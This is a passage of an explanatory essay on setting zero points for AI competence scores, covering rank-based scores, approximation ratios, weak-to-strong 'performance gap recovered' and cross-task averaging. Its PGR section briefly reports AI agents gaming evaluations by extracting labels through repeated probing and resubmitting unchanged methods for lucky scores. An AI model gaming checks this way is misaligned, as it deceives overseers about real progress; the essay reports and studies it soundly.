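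The aim was a scale that could support claims such as "Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is better at Go than IBM's Deep Blue was at chess." Ranks work for this because they don't depend on units. The C-score stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of utility, not only positive affine ones. For example, cubing every tower's height changes the competence scores but not the order of the six pairs, so every C-score stays the same.

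Using ranks also limits how much a terrible action can distort the score. An agent that takes the action worth 10 from the list of 0, 10 and 20 scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth action raises this to 1 bit, whether that action is worth −1 or −1000.

Duplicate actions remain a problem, as Alex Mennen points out in a comment on the post. Choosing the action worth 20 scores 1.58 bits with the original list, but 1 bit if the list contains that action twice.

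### What ranks leave out

Mennen also objects that ranks discard the size of differences. One agent chooses the 0.9 from actions worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and another chooses the 0.1 from actions worth 0, 0.1 and 1. Both took the second-best of three, so both earn 0.58 bits, but with a random policy as the zero, their competence scores are 0.73 and −0.42.

In reply, levin defends the tie, arguing that in a game without chance, any numbers that preserve the order of the outcomes represent the preferences equally well. Mennen answers that an agent who knew every payoff would have no reason to miss the best action. If the agents chose wrongly because they misjudged the payoffs, a small error would explain the first agent's choice, but only a large one would explain the second's. Mennen's argument seems stronger for a measure of competence, since most tasks worth scoring involve uncertainty.

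A high C-score may also reflect only a small gain in utility. If half of all solutions to a problem have a utility of at least 0.99 and the maximum is 1, then 1 bit is enough to reach 0.99 and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes the same point about AI risk, arguing that there is no reason to fear a machine whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

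Scoring by rank can even reverse the order of two agents when their results vary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages the bits over the possible outcomes. Suppose one agent always stacks the third-best pair of blocks, which earns 1 bit and averages 15.5 cm. Another stacks the best pair half the time and the worst pair the other half, which earns 1.29 bits but averages only 15 cm. The second agent scores higher, although anyone who wants tall towers should prefer the first.

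*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also weights each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome, to account for the sizes of utility differences. The result then depends on the worst outcome's utility, even if that outcome never happens. With outcomes worth 0, 10 and 20, all equally likely by default, reaching 20 earns 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1000 with zero probability raises this to 1.57 bits.

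### Repetition and the choice of distribution

Repeating a task inflates the C-score, as levin shows with the number game. If a player picks 8 in a single round, 3 of the 10 possible choices (8, 9 and 10) do at least as well, so the player earns 1.74 bits. After two rounds of 8, only 15 of the 100 possible sequences have a total at least as high, which gives 2.74 bits. After four rounds, 495 of 10,000 sequences do, which gives 4.34 bits. The player has only repeated one good answer, and its competence score stays at 0.56 throughout.

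Vanessa Kosoy suggests in a comment drawing random computer programs instead of random sequences of choices. A program that always picks 9 then has a fixed chance of being drawn and beats the player however long the game is, so the score can't grow without limit.

Estimating a skilled agent's C-score also takes far more samples than estimating a random average. If only one action in a million would match the agent's, a scorer needs about a million random tries to expect a single match. After a thousand tries without a match, the scorer can conclude, with roughly 95% confidence, only that the score is at least 8.4 bits. As a remedy, levin considers sampling mostly good policies and correcting for the bias, but this requires a better optimizer than the agent under test.

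*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a probability distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Two bits then mean that the chance of doing this well by default was 1 in 4. Duplicates no longer matter if the distribution assigns an outcome the same total probability however many times it is listed. But a commenter on the post objects that finding the right distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and anyone who could say how likely it is by default in each place would already have measured most of the difficulty.

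## Using the worst policy or a default policy as the zero

Setting the worst policy at 0 doesn't require choosing a distribution over actions. Listing the same action more than once doesn't change the worst policy's value, so duplicates don't move the zero. Every score lies between 0 and 1, because the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

### The precedent in approximation algorithms

Computer scientists have scored algorithms this way since the 1970s. Many optimization problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, have no known fast method that always finds the best solution. Researchers instead design fast algorithms that find a fairly good solution, and they prove how close it must come to the best. They usually state this guarantee as a ratio of the two solutions' values, for example a tour at most twice as long as the shortest.

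*Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) shows that a solution can meet such a guarantee and still be the worst possible. Its example uses graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and lines between some of them (edges). A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and the task is to find the smallest. A standard algorithm repeatedly picks an edge with neither end in the cover and adds both ends. Any cover needs at least one end of each of those edges, so the result is never more than twice the minimum size. But the picked edges can together include every vertex in the graph, in which case the algorithm returns the worst possible cover.

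The differential approximation ratio gives that solution a 0:

δ = (ω − m) / (ω − opt)

Here m is the value of the algorithm's solution, opt is the best value and ω is the worst. This is the competence score with the worst solution as the baseline.

Ausiello and Paschos trace the ratio to 1977. Zemel's *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* (1981) criticized the customary percentage error and listed properties that a proper measure should have. Paschos and Demange, in *On an approximation measure* (1996), derived the differential ratio from axioms. These require that a better solution get a better score and that an affine transformation of the values leave the scores unchanged. They proved that no function of m and opt alone can satisfy both requirements. For example, suppose the best value is 10 and two solutions have values of 8 and 6. Doubling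 every value and subtracting 10 leaves the best at 10 and moves the 8 to 6, so a score that used only m and opt would have to give 8 and 6 the same score. The measure therefore needs a third value, and Paschos and Demange use the worst.

In *z-Approximations*, Hassin and Khuller (2001) define α as the gap between a solution's value and the optimum, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst values. The score, with the worst solution as zero, is therefore 1 − α. For the shortest-tour problem, they found fast algorithms that guarantee a score of at least 1/2 when distances may differ by direction and 2/3 when they don't. *Approximation of the Double Travelling Salesman Problem with Multiple Stacks* (2020) cites a later result that raises the 2/3 guarantee to just under 3/4. In numerical optimization, α is called the "relative approximation ratio", which *On Load Shedding in Complex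 Event Processing* (2013) describes as widely used.

Moving the zero also changes which problems look easy. In graph colouring, the aim is to use as few colours as possible while giving neighbouring vertices different colours. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee staying within any fixed multiple of the minimum, yet Ausiello and Paschos report one that guarantees a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. The worst solution gives every vertex its own colour, so a solution can be far from the minimum and still score well. If a graph has 100 vertices and needs 3 colours, a solution with 20 colours uses almost seven times the minimum but scores (100 − 20) / (100 − 3), or 0.82. Vertex cover looks harder instead. A fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within twice the minimum, but none can guarantee any fixed differential ratio above 0 unless P = NP, which most computer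 scientists doubt.

### One solution described two ways

Suppose 100 people belong to ten teams of ten, and an organizer wants the largest possible panel with no two members from the same team. In the corresponding graph, each person is a vertex and an edge joins every pair of teammates. The panel is an independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. The people left out form a vertex cover, because every pair of teammates includes at least one person not on the panel.

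The largest panel has 10 members and leaves out 90 people, so the smallest vertex cover has 90 vertices. An organizer who invites only 5 people leaves out 95.

| Description | Result | Best | Worst | Ordinary ratio | Score with the worst at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover (smaller is better) | 95 | 90 | 100 | 90/95 = 0.95 | (100 − 95) / (100 − 90) = 0.50 |
| Independent set (larger is better) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5/10 = 0.50 | (5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.50 |

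The organizer did one thing, but the ordinary ratio calls it nearly perfect or mediocre depending on whether we count the people left out or the people invited. If utility is minus the size of the cover, adding 100 gives the size of the panel, so the two descriptions differ by a constant. (Reversing the sign of a utility function and still maximizing it is a different operation, since that swaps the best and worst policies.)

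The worst value also depends on which solutions the rules allow. If the organizer must keep inviting people until nobody else fits, every permitted panel has 10 members, so the best and worst values are equal. Ausiello and Paschos set the ratio to 1 in such cases, which is reasonable for a guarantee about an algorithm because any solution the algorithm returns is optimal. A competence score is better left undefined here, as it was for four blocks of equal height.

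### What the worst case costs

Finding the worst policy can be as hard as finding the best. The worst vertex cover is easy to find because it is the set of all vertices, but the worst solution to the shortest-tour problem is the longest tour, which Ausiello and Paschos note is as hard to find as the shortest. For a game-playing agent, the scorer might have to train a second agent to lose as badly as possible. If the second agent learns poorly, the zero will be too high.

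A scorer who can't find the worst value can still bound the score. In the tower task, the worst policy averages 13 cm, which gives the agent averaging 16.5 cm a score of 0.875. Suppose the scorer doesn't know the worst average. Each block is at least 5 cm high, so no policy can average less than 10 cm, and a zero of 10 gives (16.5 − 10) / (17 − 10), or 0.93. If a search for bad policies finds one that averages 14 cm, a zero of 14 gives (16.5 − 14) / (17 − 14), or 0.83. The true score lies between 0.83 and 0.93. Ausiello and Paschos describe earlier work on the longest-tour problem that used a zero like the 10, a quickly computed number below the value of every solution.

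Sometimes there is no worst value. An agent that is penalized for each step and can wander forever can always do worse by wandering longer. The scorer must therefore set a time limit, which determines the zero. In the earlier grid example, an agent that took 12 steps on a 10-step route scored 0.60 with a limit of 15 steps. With a limit of 100 steps it would score 0.98, and the score approaches 1 as the limit grows.

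Even when the worst value is known, one terrible option can push all the other scores close to 1. An agent that obtains 10 when the best is 20 and the worst is 0 scores 0.50. Adding an option worth −1000 raises its score to 1010/1020, or 0.99. The score of an agent that obtains 18 rises from 0.90 to 0.998, so the gap between the two agents shrinks from 0.40 to 0.008.

Using the average of random choice as the zero is less vulnerable to a terrible option if that option is rare. Suppose a list has 999 actions, a third of them worth 0, a third worth 10 and a third worth 20. Random choice averages 10. Adding one action worth −1000 lowers that average to 8.99, so the score of an agent that obtains 10 rises from 0 to 0.09. With the worst policy as the zero, the same agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

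Scoring 0 on the worst-case scale can also take skill. To get every question wrong on a true-or-false exam, a student has to know all the answers. A student who knows nothing and guesses gets about half of them right, so scores around 0.50. In the tower task, stacking blocks at random also scores 0.50, and an agent that scores close to 0 must be good at telling short blocks from tall ones. A random policy is a better zero point if 0 is meant to represent "no skill".

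### Measuring from what would have happened anyway

Scorers often want to know what difference the agent made. The natural zero is then the default policy, meaning what would have happened without the agent's effort.

A default can be hard to choose because there may be several plausible ones. Suppose 92% of a surgeon's patients recover, and the best surgeon could achieve 95%. If the default is no operation, and 20% would recover without one, the surgeon scores (92 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 0.96. If this surgeon were away, the hospital would call in a colleague whose patients recover 90% of the time. Using that colleague as the default gives a score of (92 − 90) / (95 − 90), or 0.40. The first score helps a patient decide whether to have the operation, and the second helps the hospital decide how much it needs this surgeon.

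The default is easier to identify when an agent starts with something to improve. METR's *RE-Bench*, from an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, gives agents machine-learning engineering tasks with a starting solution. The normalized score is

(agent's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score),

where the reference is METR's own solution. In one task, the agent must write prompts and supporting code that get GPT-3.5, an older language model, to solve programming problems in the language Rust. The starting solution solves none of the 175 test problems and the reference solves 13%, or about 23. An agent whose program solves 10% therefore scores 0.10/0.13, or 0.77, and one whose program solves 20% beats the reference and scores 1.54.

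In another task, the agent trains the small language model GPT-2 to be a better chatbot. The starting version already has a raw score of 0.54, its average win rate against two other versions of GPT-2. An agent that submits it unchanged scores 0, so it gets no credit for work METR already did.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles results from METR's later runs, with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. Opus 4.6 averages 0.97, compared with 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages are success rates, not normalized scores, because the compilation records each result only as a success or a failure. Opus 4.6 almost always passed the threshold, but its average doesn't show how far it got from the starting solution to the reference.

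### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a default zero to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems were available to test, they had a small language model supervise a larger one. Each experiment needs three measurements:

1. The researchers train the small model on correct labels and measure its performance (weak).
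2. The small model labels new examples, with some mistakes. The researchers train the large model on those labels and measure its performance (weak-to-strong).
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance sets the top of the scale (strong ceiling).

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The small model is a sensible default because training pushes the large model to copy its labels, including the mistakes. A perfect copy would score 0, and Burns and colleagues expect this result with unlimited training data.

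In practice, the large models nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. When the gap between the models was widest, training that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the PGR ranged from close to 0 with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when the two models were similar in size. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

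On the chess puzzles, the PGR also fell as the student got larger. A larger student has a higher ceiling, so its PGR can be lower even if it solves more puzzles. Suppose a supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, its student solves 50% and the student's ceiling is 60%, for a PGR of 0.50. A larger student with the same supervisor that solves 55% and has a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of 0.375.

Researchers still use PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the formula unchanged, and in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues made PGR the target for nine AI agents that ran their own experiments. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

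This is a large improvement, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some also learned the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified such hacks. It also reports a fairer test, in which the researchers applied the two best methods to new subjects. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

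Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, use a related score, the "closed fraction", for training that reduces unwanted behaviour in a model:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model before this training, and 1 is a perfect benchmark score. If the benchmark score is the share of tests passed, the closed fraction is the share of failures that the training removed. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the gap, and so does going from 0.20 to 0.60. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Each figure is a geometric mean over several benchmarks for that problem.

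A closed fraction of 0.5 is not equivalent to a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 1 means matching the score that the same large model achieved with correct labels, whereas a closed fraction of 1 requires a perfect score, which may be out of reach for any model if, for example, a benchmark contains mistakes.

### Which default, and how close it is to the ceiling

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) shows that PGR can make weak supervision look useful even when training the large model directly on a few correct labels would have worked better. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which is the excess error of the directly trained model divided by that of the model trained on weak labels. Excess error is the amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error.

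Suppose the excess error is 30% for the supervisor, 20% for its student, 15% for the directly trained model and 10% for the ceiling. The PGR is (30 − 20) / (30 − 10), or 0.5, so the student appears to have recovered half the gap. The outperforming ratio is 15/20, or 0.75, and any value below 1 means direct training would have been better. If the directly trained model is the zero of a competence score, the student scores (15 − 20) / (15 − 10), or −1. The directly trained model is a more informative default than the supervisor for someone deciding whether to use weak supervision at all.

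Any default policy makes a poor zero if its score is already close to the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B, a language model of similar size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the supervisor's accuracy was 0.116 and the ceiling was 0.126. Because the gap was only 0.010, a gain of one percentage point would move a student's performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0 to 1. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor's 0.894 was above the ceiling of 0.891. A reference below the zero reverses the scale, as with the TRPO scores. The paper treats PGR as invalid in this case and omits it.

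The size of the test set also affects how precisely PGR can be measured. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) checked its results on 500 mathematics problems against a set of 5,000. On the smaller set, the supervisor solved 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. For a student that solves about 17%, the standard error with 500 problems is about 1.7 points, or 0.2 on the PGR scale. On the larger set, where the gap was 10.8 points, it is about 0.05. The paper reports consistent results on both sets. PGR was slightly lower on the larger one, which the paper attributes to the supervisor's lower accuracy there (9.3%). But lowering the zero alone would raise the PGR of any student below the ceiling, so the fall must come from the higher ceiling on the larger set (20.1%), a drop in the student's own accuracy, or both.

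Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large, which keeps noise from dominating the score. Agents can also exploit noise. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 runs for cheating, and one of the main tricks was resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

When the gap is small, a scorer can report the raw difference from the default with its margin of error, or find a harder task. Switching to a random or worst-case zero would widen the scale and make the score more stable, but the score would no longer measure improvement over the default.

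| Zero point | What it assumes | What it costs to compute | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | A distribution over actions, policies or outcomes | Usually little, since the scorer can average many random runs | Duplicate actions, terrible actions that random choice often hits, and the length of the task |
| Worst-case policy | A lowest value exists, and the rules settle which policies count | Nothing if the worst is obvious, otherwise up to as much as finding the best | A single terrible option, however rare, or an arbitrary time limit |
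| Default policy | One account of what would happen without the agent | One measurement if a starting solution exists, more if the scorer has to train or predict the default | A choice among several plausible defaults, and noise when the default is close to the ceiling |

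## Testing whether the zero point changes a ranking

Random, worst-case and default zeros all put policies in the same order on a single task, so a scorer who only needs that order doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters when the scorer averages results over several tasks or compares how well one policy serves different goals.

### One task, one order

Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and measure both from the same zero to the same ceiling. Subtracting one score c from the other removes V(b) from the numerator:

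c(π₁) − c(π₂) = (V(π₁) − V(π₂)) / (V\* − V(b))

The zero lies below the ceiling, so the denominator is positive and the policy with the higher value always has the higher score. For the tower agents that average 16.5 and 14 cm, the gap in scores grows from 0.15 with an empty table as the zero to 1.25 with a random pair, but the first agent scores higher every time.

This proof assumes that all agents share the same ceiling. Everitt and colleagues instead give each agent its own ceiling, the best it could do with its capabilities, so changing the zero point can reverse a ranking even on a single task. Suppose one agent averages 16 cm and could reach 16.5 cm, while another averages 16.4 cm and could reach 17 cm. With the zero point at an empty table (0 cm), the first agent leads by 0.970 to 0.965. With it at the random average of 15 cm, the second agent leads by 0.70 (1.4/2) to 0.67 (1/1.5).

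### Converting a score to a new zero

The effect of the zero is easier to see in a policy's shortfall, the amount by which its score is below 1:

1 − c = (V\* − V(π)) / (V\* − V(b))

The numerator is the policy's regret, which doesn't depend on the zero. Now let w be the score that a new baseline gets on the old scale. The new baseline is itself a policy, so its shortfall is

1 − w = (V\* − V(b<sub>new</sub>)) / (V\* − V(b<sub>old</sub>)).

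Dividing the policy's old shortfall by this one cancels the old denominator and leaves (V\* − V(π)) / (V\* − V(b<sub>new</sub>)), the policy's shortfall on the new scale. So

1 − c<sub>new</sub> = (1 − c<sub>old</sub>) / (1 − w).

In the tower task, a random pair scores 0.5 when the worst pair is the zero point. Making the random pair the zero point therefore doubles every shortfall from the maximum score of 1. The better agent's shortfall rises from 0.125 to 0.25, giving a score of 0.75. The clumsy agent's rises from 0.75 to 1.5, giving a score of −0.50.

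A reader can convert a published score to one with a random policy as the zero point without knowing the original utilities, provided the random policy's score on the same scale is also published. If the published score is 0.90 and a random policy scores 0.60, the converted score is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75. If the random policy scores 0.95 instead, the same 0.90 becomes −1.

### Two tasks, two winners

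Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case policy | 0 | 0 |
| Random policy | 0 | 80 |
| Default policy | 50 | 50 |
| Best policy | 100 | 100 |
| Agent A | 60 | 85 |
| Agent B | 40 | 95 |

Agent A scores higher on task 1 and agent B scores higher on task 2, wherever the zero point is set. But the choice of zero point can change which agent has the higher mean score.

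| Zero point | A's scores | A's mean | B's scores | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case policy | 0.60, 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.40, 0.95 | 0.675 |
| Random policy | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.40, 0.75 | 0.575 |
| Default policy | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.20, 0.90 | 0.35 |

Policy A leads task 1 by 20 points, and policy B leads task 2 by 10. With the worst-case zero, both tasks span 100 points from zero to ceiling, so a point counts equally on each and A wins. The default zero cuts both spans to 50, which changes the scores, but points still count equally and A still wins. With the random zero, the spans are 100 and 20, so a point on task 2 counts five times as much as a point on task 1, and B wins.

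Choosing a zero for each task therefore sets that task's weight, 1 / (V\* − V(b)). The subtraction in the numerator shifts both agents' means by the same amount, so it can't affect their order. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining several utility functions, also notes that shifting a utility function doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, but rescaling it can. The choice of zeros affects averages over Atari games in the same way.

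A scorer who could pick a different zero for each task could reproduce any set of positive weights. Using the same rule for every task, such as setting zero at a random policy's score, removes that freedom, but the resulting weights still need to be justified. The case for B is that random play already gets 80 points on task 2, so skill can only account for the last 20, and B gets most of them. But the same rule gives the most weight to tasks on which almost any behaviour does well. If random play got 99 points on task 2, a point there would count a hundred times as much as a point on task 1.

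The ranking cannot change if one agent leads on every task, since no positive weights can then put the other ahead. It also stays the same if changing the zero points multiplies all the spans by the same number. For A and B, the winner changes when the span of task 2 falls below half that of task 1. With task 1's zero at 0, that happens when task 2's zero is above 50.

### Averages that don't depend on the zero

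Engineers who compare computers have long faced a similar problem when they divide each machine's results by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product). Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, apply this to programs that learn by trial and error. If each program's result is divided by a reference program's, changing the reference can change the ranking under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean, because the reference cancels.

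This remedy fails for competence scores because the zero also appears in the numerator. The geometric means of A and B are 0.71 and 0.62 with the worst-case zero, but 0.39 and 0.55 with the random one, so the ranking still reverses. With the default zero, B has one negative score, so its geometric mean is undefined.

Ranking agents by the geometric mean of their shortfalls gives the same order whichever zero point we choose. By the conversion formula, a new zero point multiplies every agent's shortfall on a task by the same number, which cancels when we compare two agents. B's mean shortfall is about 0.71 times A's under all three zero points, so B always ranks above A. The drawback is that an agent with a perfect result on one task has a mean shortfall of 0, so no other agent can rank above it, however badly it does on the other tasks.

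Ranks are also unaffected by the choice of zero, since it never alters the order within a task. *What are the best systems?* (2022) tested this on synthetic scores by multiplying the results of one task by a constant. Doubling them was enough to produce an error of more than 90% in a ranking based on means, while a ranking based on ranks stayed the same. But ranks discard the distances between scores, which *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes as a drawback. Here, A and B tie with one win each, although A's lead is twice the size of B's.

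Jordan and colleagues prefer percentiles. They replace each result with the share of a reference group's runs that did no better, which accounts for how hard a given improvement is. The scorer then has to choose a reference group instead of a zero point. They consider random policies a poor choice because most of them do badly, so every serious program scores close to 1.

### One policy under two goals

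Changing the zero point can reverse a ranking even without averaging. Suppose a cleaning robot follows a fixed routine, and its owner wants to know whether the routine is better at saving the battery or at cleaning the floor. Each goal has its own utility function, with a worst value of 0 and a best value of 100.

| | Saving the battery | Cleaning the floor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's routine | 70 | 50 |
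| A random routine | 60 | 10 |
| Score from the worst-case zero | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score from the random zero | 10/40 = 0.25 | 40/90 = 0.44 |

The robot's routine looks better at cleaning than at saving the battery when a random routine sets the zero point, and the order is reversed on the other scale. A random routine already saves a fair amount of energy, so the robot gains little over it on battery use, but it leaves the floor much cleaner than a random routine would. The order changes when the random value for the battery passes 46, because at 46 the battery shortfall, 30 / (100 − 46), equals the cleaning shortfall, 50/90.

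The owner can't settle the matter by noting that both columns score the same routine, because the single-task result covers two policies scored under one utility function. Here, one policy is scored under two utility functions, each with its own denominator. The reversal also matters to anyone who infers an agent's goals from competence scores, since which goal scores highest depends on the zero point.

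### Checking a comparison

The scorer should list the zeros that a reasonable critic might prefer before looking at any scores. Unless one agent leads the other on every task, the scorer then recomputes each pair's mean scores under every zero on the list and finds where their order reverses. In the example above, with task 1's zero at 0, the order reverses when task 2's zero is 50. If the baseline is worth 0 on task 1 and somewhere between 45 and 55 on task 2, the comparison is unresolved, even if the best estimate favours A.

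Small denominators need a separate check because they combine a large weight with a noisy score. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in SWE-Perf, a benchmark that tests how well coding agents make software run faster. They reran its official solutions on four types of cloud machine. The median solution changed the running time by only −0.03%, while the typical variation between runs was 1.41 percentage points, about 43 times as large. If the original program scores 0 and the official solution scores 1, timing noise alone could move a score by dozens of units. On another benchmark, GSO, the median solution cut the running time by 54.2%, and the noise was only 0.07 times as large as the change.

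The value of the baseline is usually an estimate as well, and its error carries over to every score. For a small error,

standard error of the score due to the baseline = (1 − c) × standard error of V(b) / (V\* − V(b)).

Suppose the random average on task 2 has a standard error of 1 point. The span is 20 points, so this adds an error of about 0.04 to A's score of 0.25 and 0.01 to B's score of 0.75. A policy at the ceiling is unaffected, since it scores 1 wherever the zero is set. The errors in A's and B's scores are correlated, because overestimating the random average lowers both.

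A bootstrap accounts for this dependence. The scorer repeatedly resamples, with replacement, the recorded runs of the agents and the baseline, and recomputes the whole comparison each time, using the same resampled baseline for every agent. The share of repetitions in which A leads shows how secure the lead is. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares combinations of language models and the software around them, confirms that its reference values stay positive in the bootstrap samples as well as in the main estimates. For a competence score, the equivalent check is that V\* − V(b) stays positive. If it doesn't in some samples, the task may not be able to support a score.

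Taking reference points from the tested agents can also make rankings unstable. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification* uses the lowest and highest results among its bootstrap samples as the ends of the scale. Suppose a scorer similarly sets the zero at the lower of A's and B's results on each task and leaves the ceiling at 100. The zeros are 40 on task 1 and 85 on task 2, and B wins by 0.33 to 0.17. A third agent then joins and scores 50 on task 1 and 0 on task 2. This lowers the zero on task 2 to 0, and A now beats B by 0.59 to 0.48, although their raw scores haven't changed.

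Moving the top of the scale also changes the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the upper references as stronger models became available and cautions that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

The final report should state which comparisons hold when the zero point changes. For A and B, it would give A's lead under the worst-case and default zeros, B's lead under the random zero, and the point where the ranking flips, which is a zero of 50 on task 2 when task 1's zero is 0. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in their audit of coding benchmarks, although they varied a floor instead of a zero point. SWE-fficiency, another benchmark for speeding up software, divides an agent's speedup by the official solution's, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes a harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low values.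 The worst 10 of its 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's total weight. Raising the floor to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight agents and reversed 8 of the 28 pairwise comparisons. Readers can place more trust in the 20 comparisons that held.

### Whether competence at different goals is comparable

A sceptic can object that no zero makes the robot's two scores comparable. Economists and philosophers have argued about the same problem for people. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) cites Robbins (1935) for the classical objection to comparing one person's utility with another's. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) explain that utility functions alone can't support such comparisons because each person's unit is arbitrary, so it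 is meaningless to say that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

A competence score doesn't depend on the units of utility, so "70% of the way from worst to best for the battery and 50% for the floor" remains true if we rescale either utility function. But equal fractions may not represent equal achievements. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is reluctant to say that someone has great optimization power just because they are perfectly happy watching television at home. Such a person could score 1 with almost no effort, while an inventor with a very demanding goal might score 0.30. The scores show how far each goal is met, but they don't show that the television watcher is more able than the inventor.

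Some philosophers have looked for one correct scale. Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the only way to compare people is to put everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. He thought this rule was unfair and took that as a reason to reject the preference view of well-being. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments fail to show that this is the only rule. MacAskill and colleagues instead favour rescaling the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the options. They claim that this most plausibly gives every person or moral theory an "equal say".

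Accounting for variance can reverse the robot's result again. Suppose the values of random routines have a standard deviation of 5 for the battery and 25 for the floor. The robot is then 10/5 = 2 standard deviations above the random average for the battery and 40/25 = 1.6 above it for the floor, so the battery is ahead again.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that variance depends on irrelevant details. Suppose an agent reads a note and then chooses between outcomes worth 0 and 1. The two possible policies have values 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/4. If the ink is equally likely to be black or blue, and a policy may react to the colour, there are four policies, with values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the variance drops to 1/8. The worst, average and best values are still 0, 0.5 and 1, so neither a worst-case zero nor a random zero has this problem.

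According to the essay, the worst-to-best scale has the best formal properties, but its author is more drawn to the random-to-best scale because an agent's job is to move outcomes from random to best. A commenter adds that the worst-to-best scale gives overwhelming weight to a moral theory in which nothing is very bad, because that theory's range from worst to best is small.

These disputes apply to mean competence, because picking the policy with the highest mean over several goals maximizes a sum of rescaled utilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents with different values, points out that scaling utilities to equal variance can leave one party expecting to lose from the compromise. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several methods that avoid direct comparisons between moral theories,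 including variance normalization, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the alternative according to every theory.

The same can happen with worst-case zeros if the scorer resets them at every decision. Suppose the first decision offers these options:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | (0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 |
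| Z | −90 | 0 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |

Y scores highest because the terrible option Z widens the span for goal 1, so the loss of 10 points is only a small fraction of it. Now suppose a second decision offers the same options with the goals swapped. Y scores highest again, and the two choices together yield 5 points for each goal, whereas choosing X both times would have yielded 10 for each. If the scorer treats both decisions as one task and sets the zeros once, the two goals have equal spans and choosing X twice gets the highest mean.

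## Combining scores across games and benchmarks

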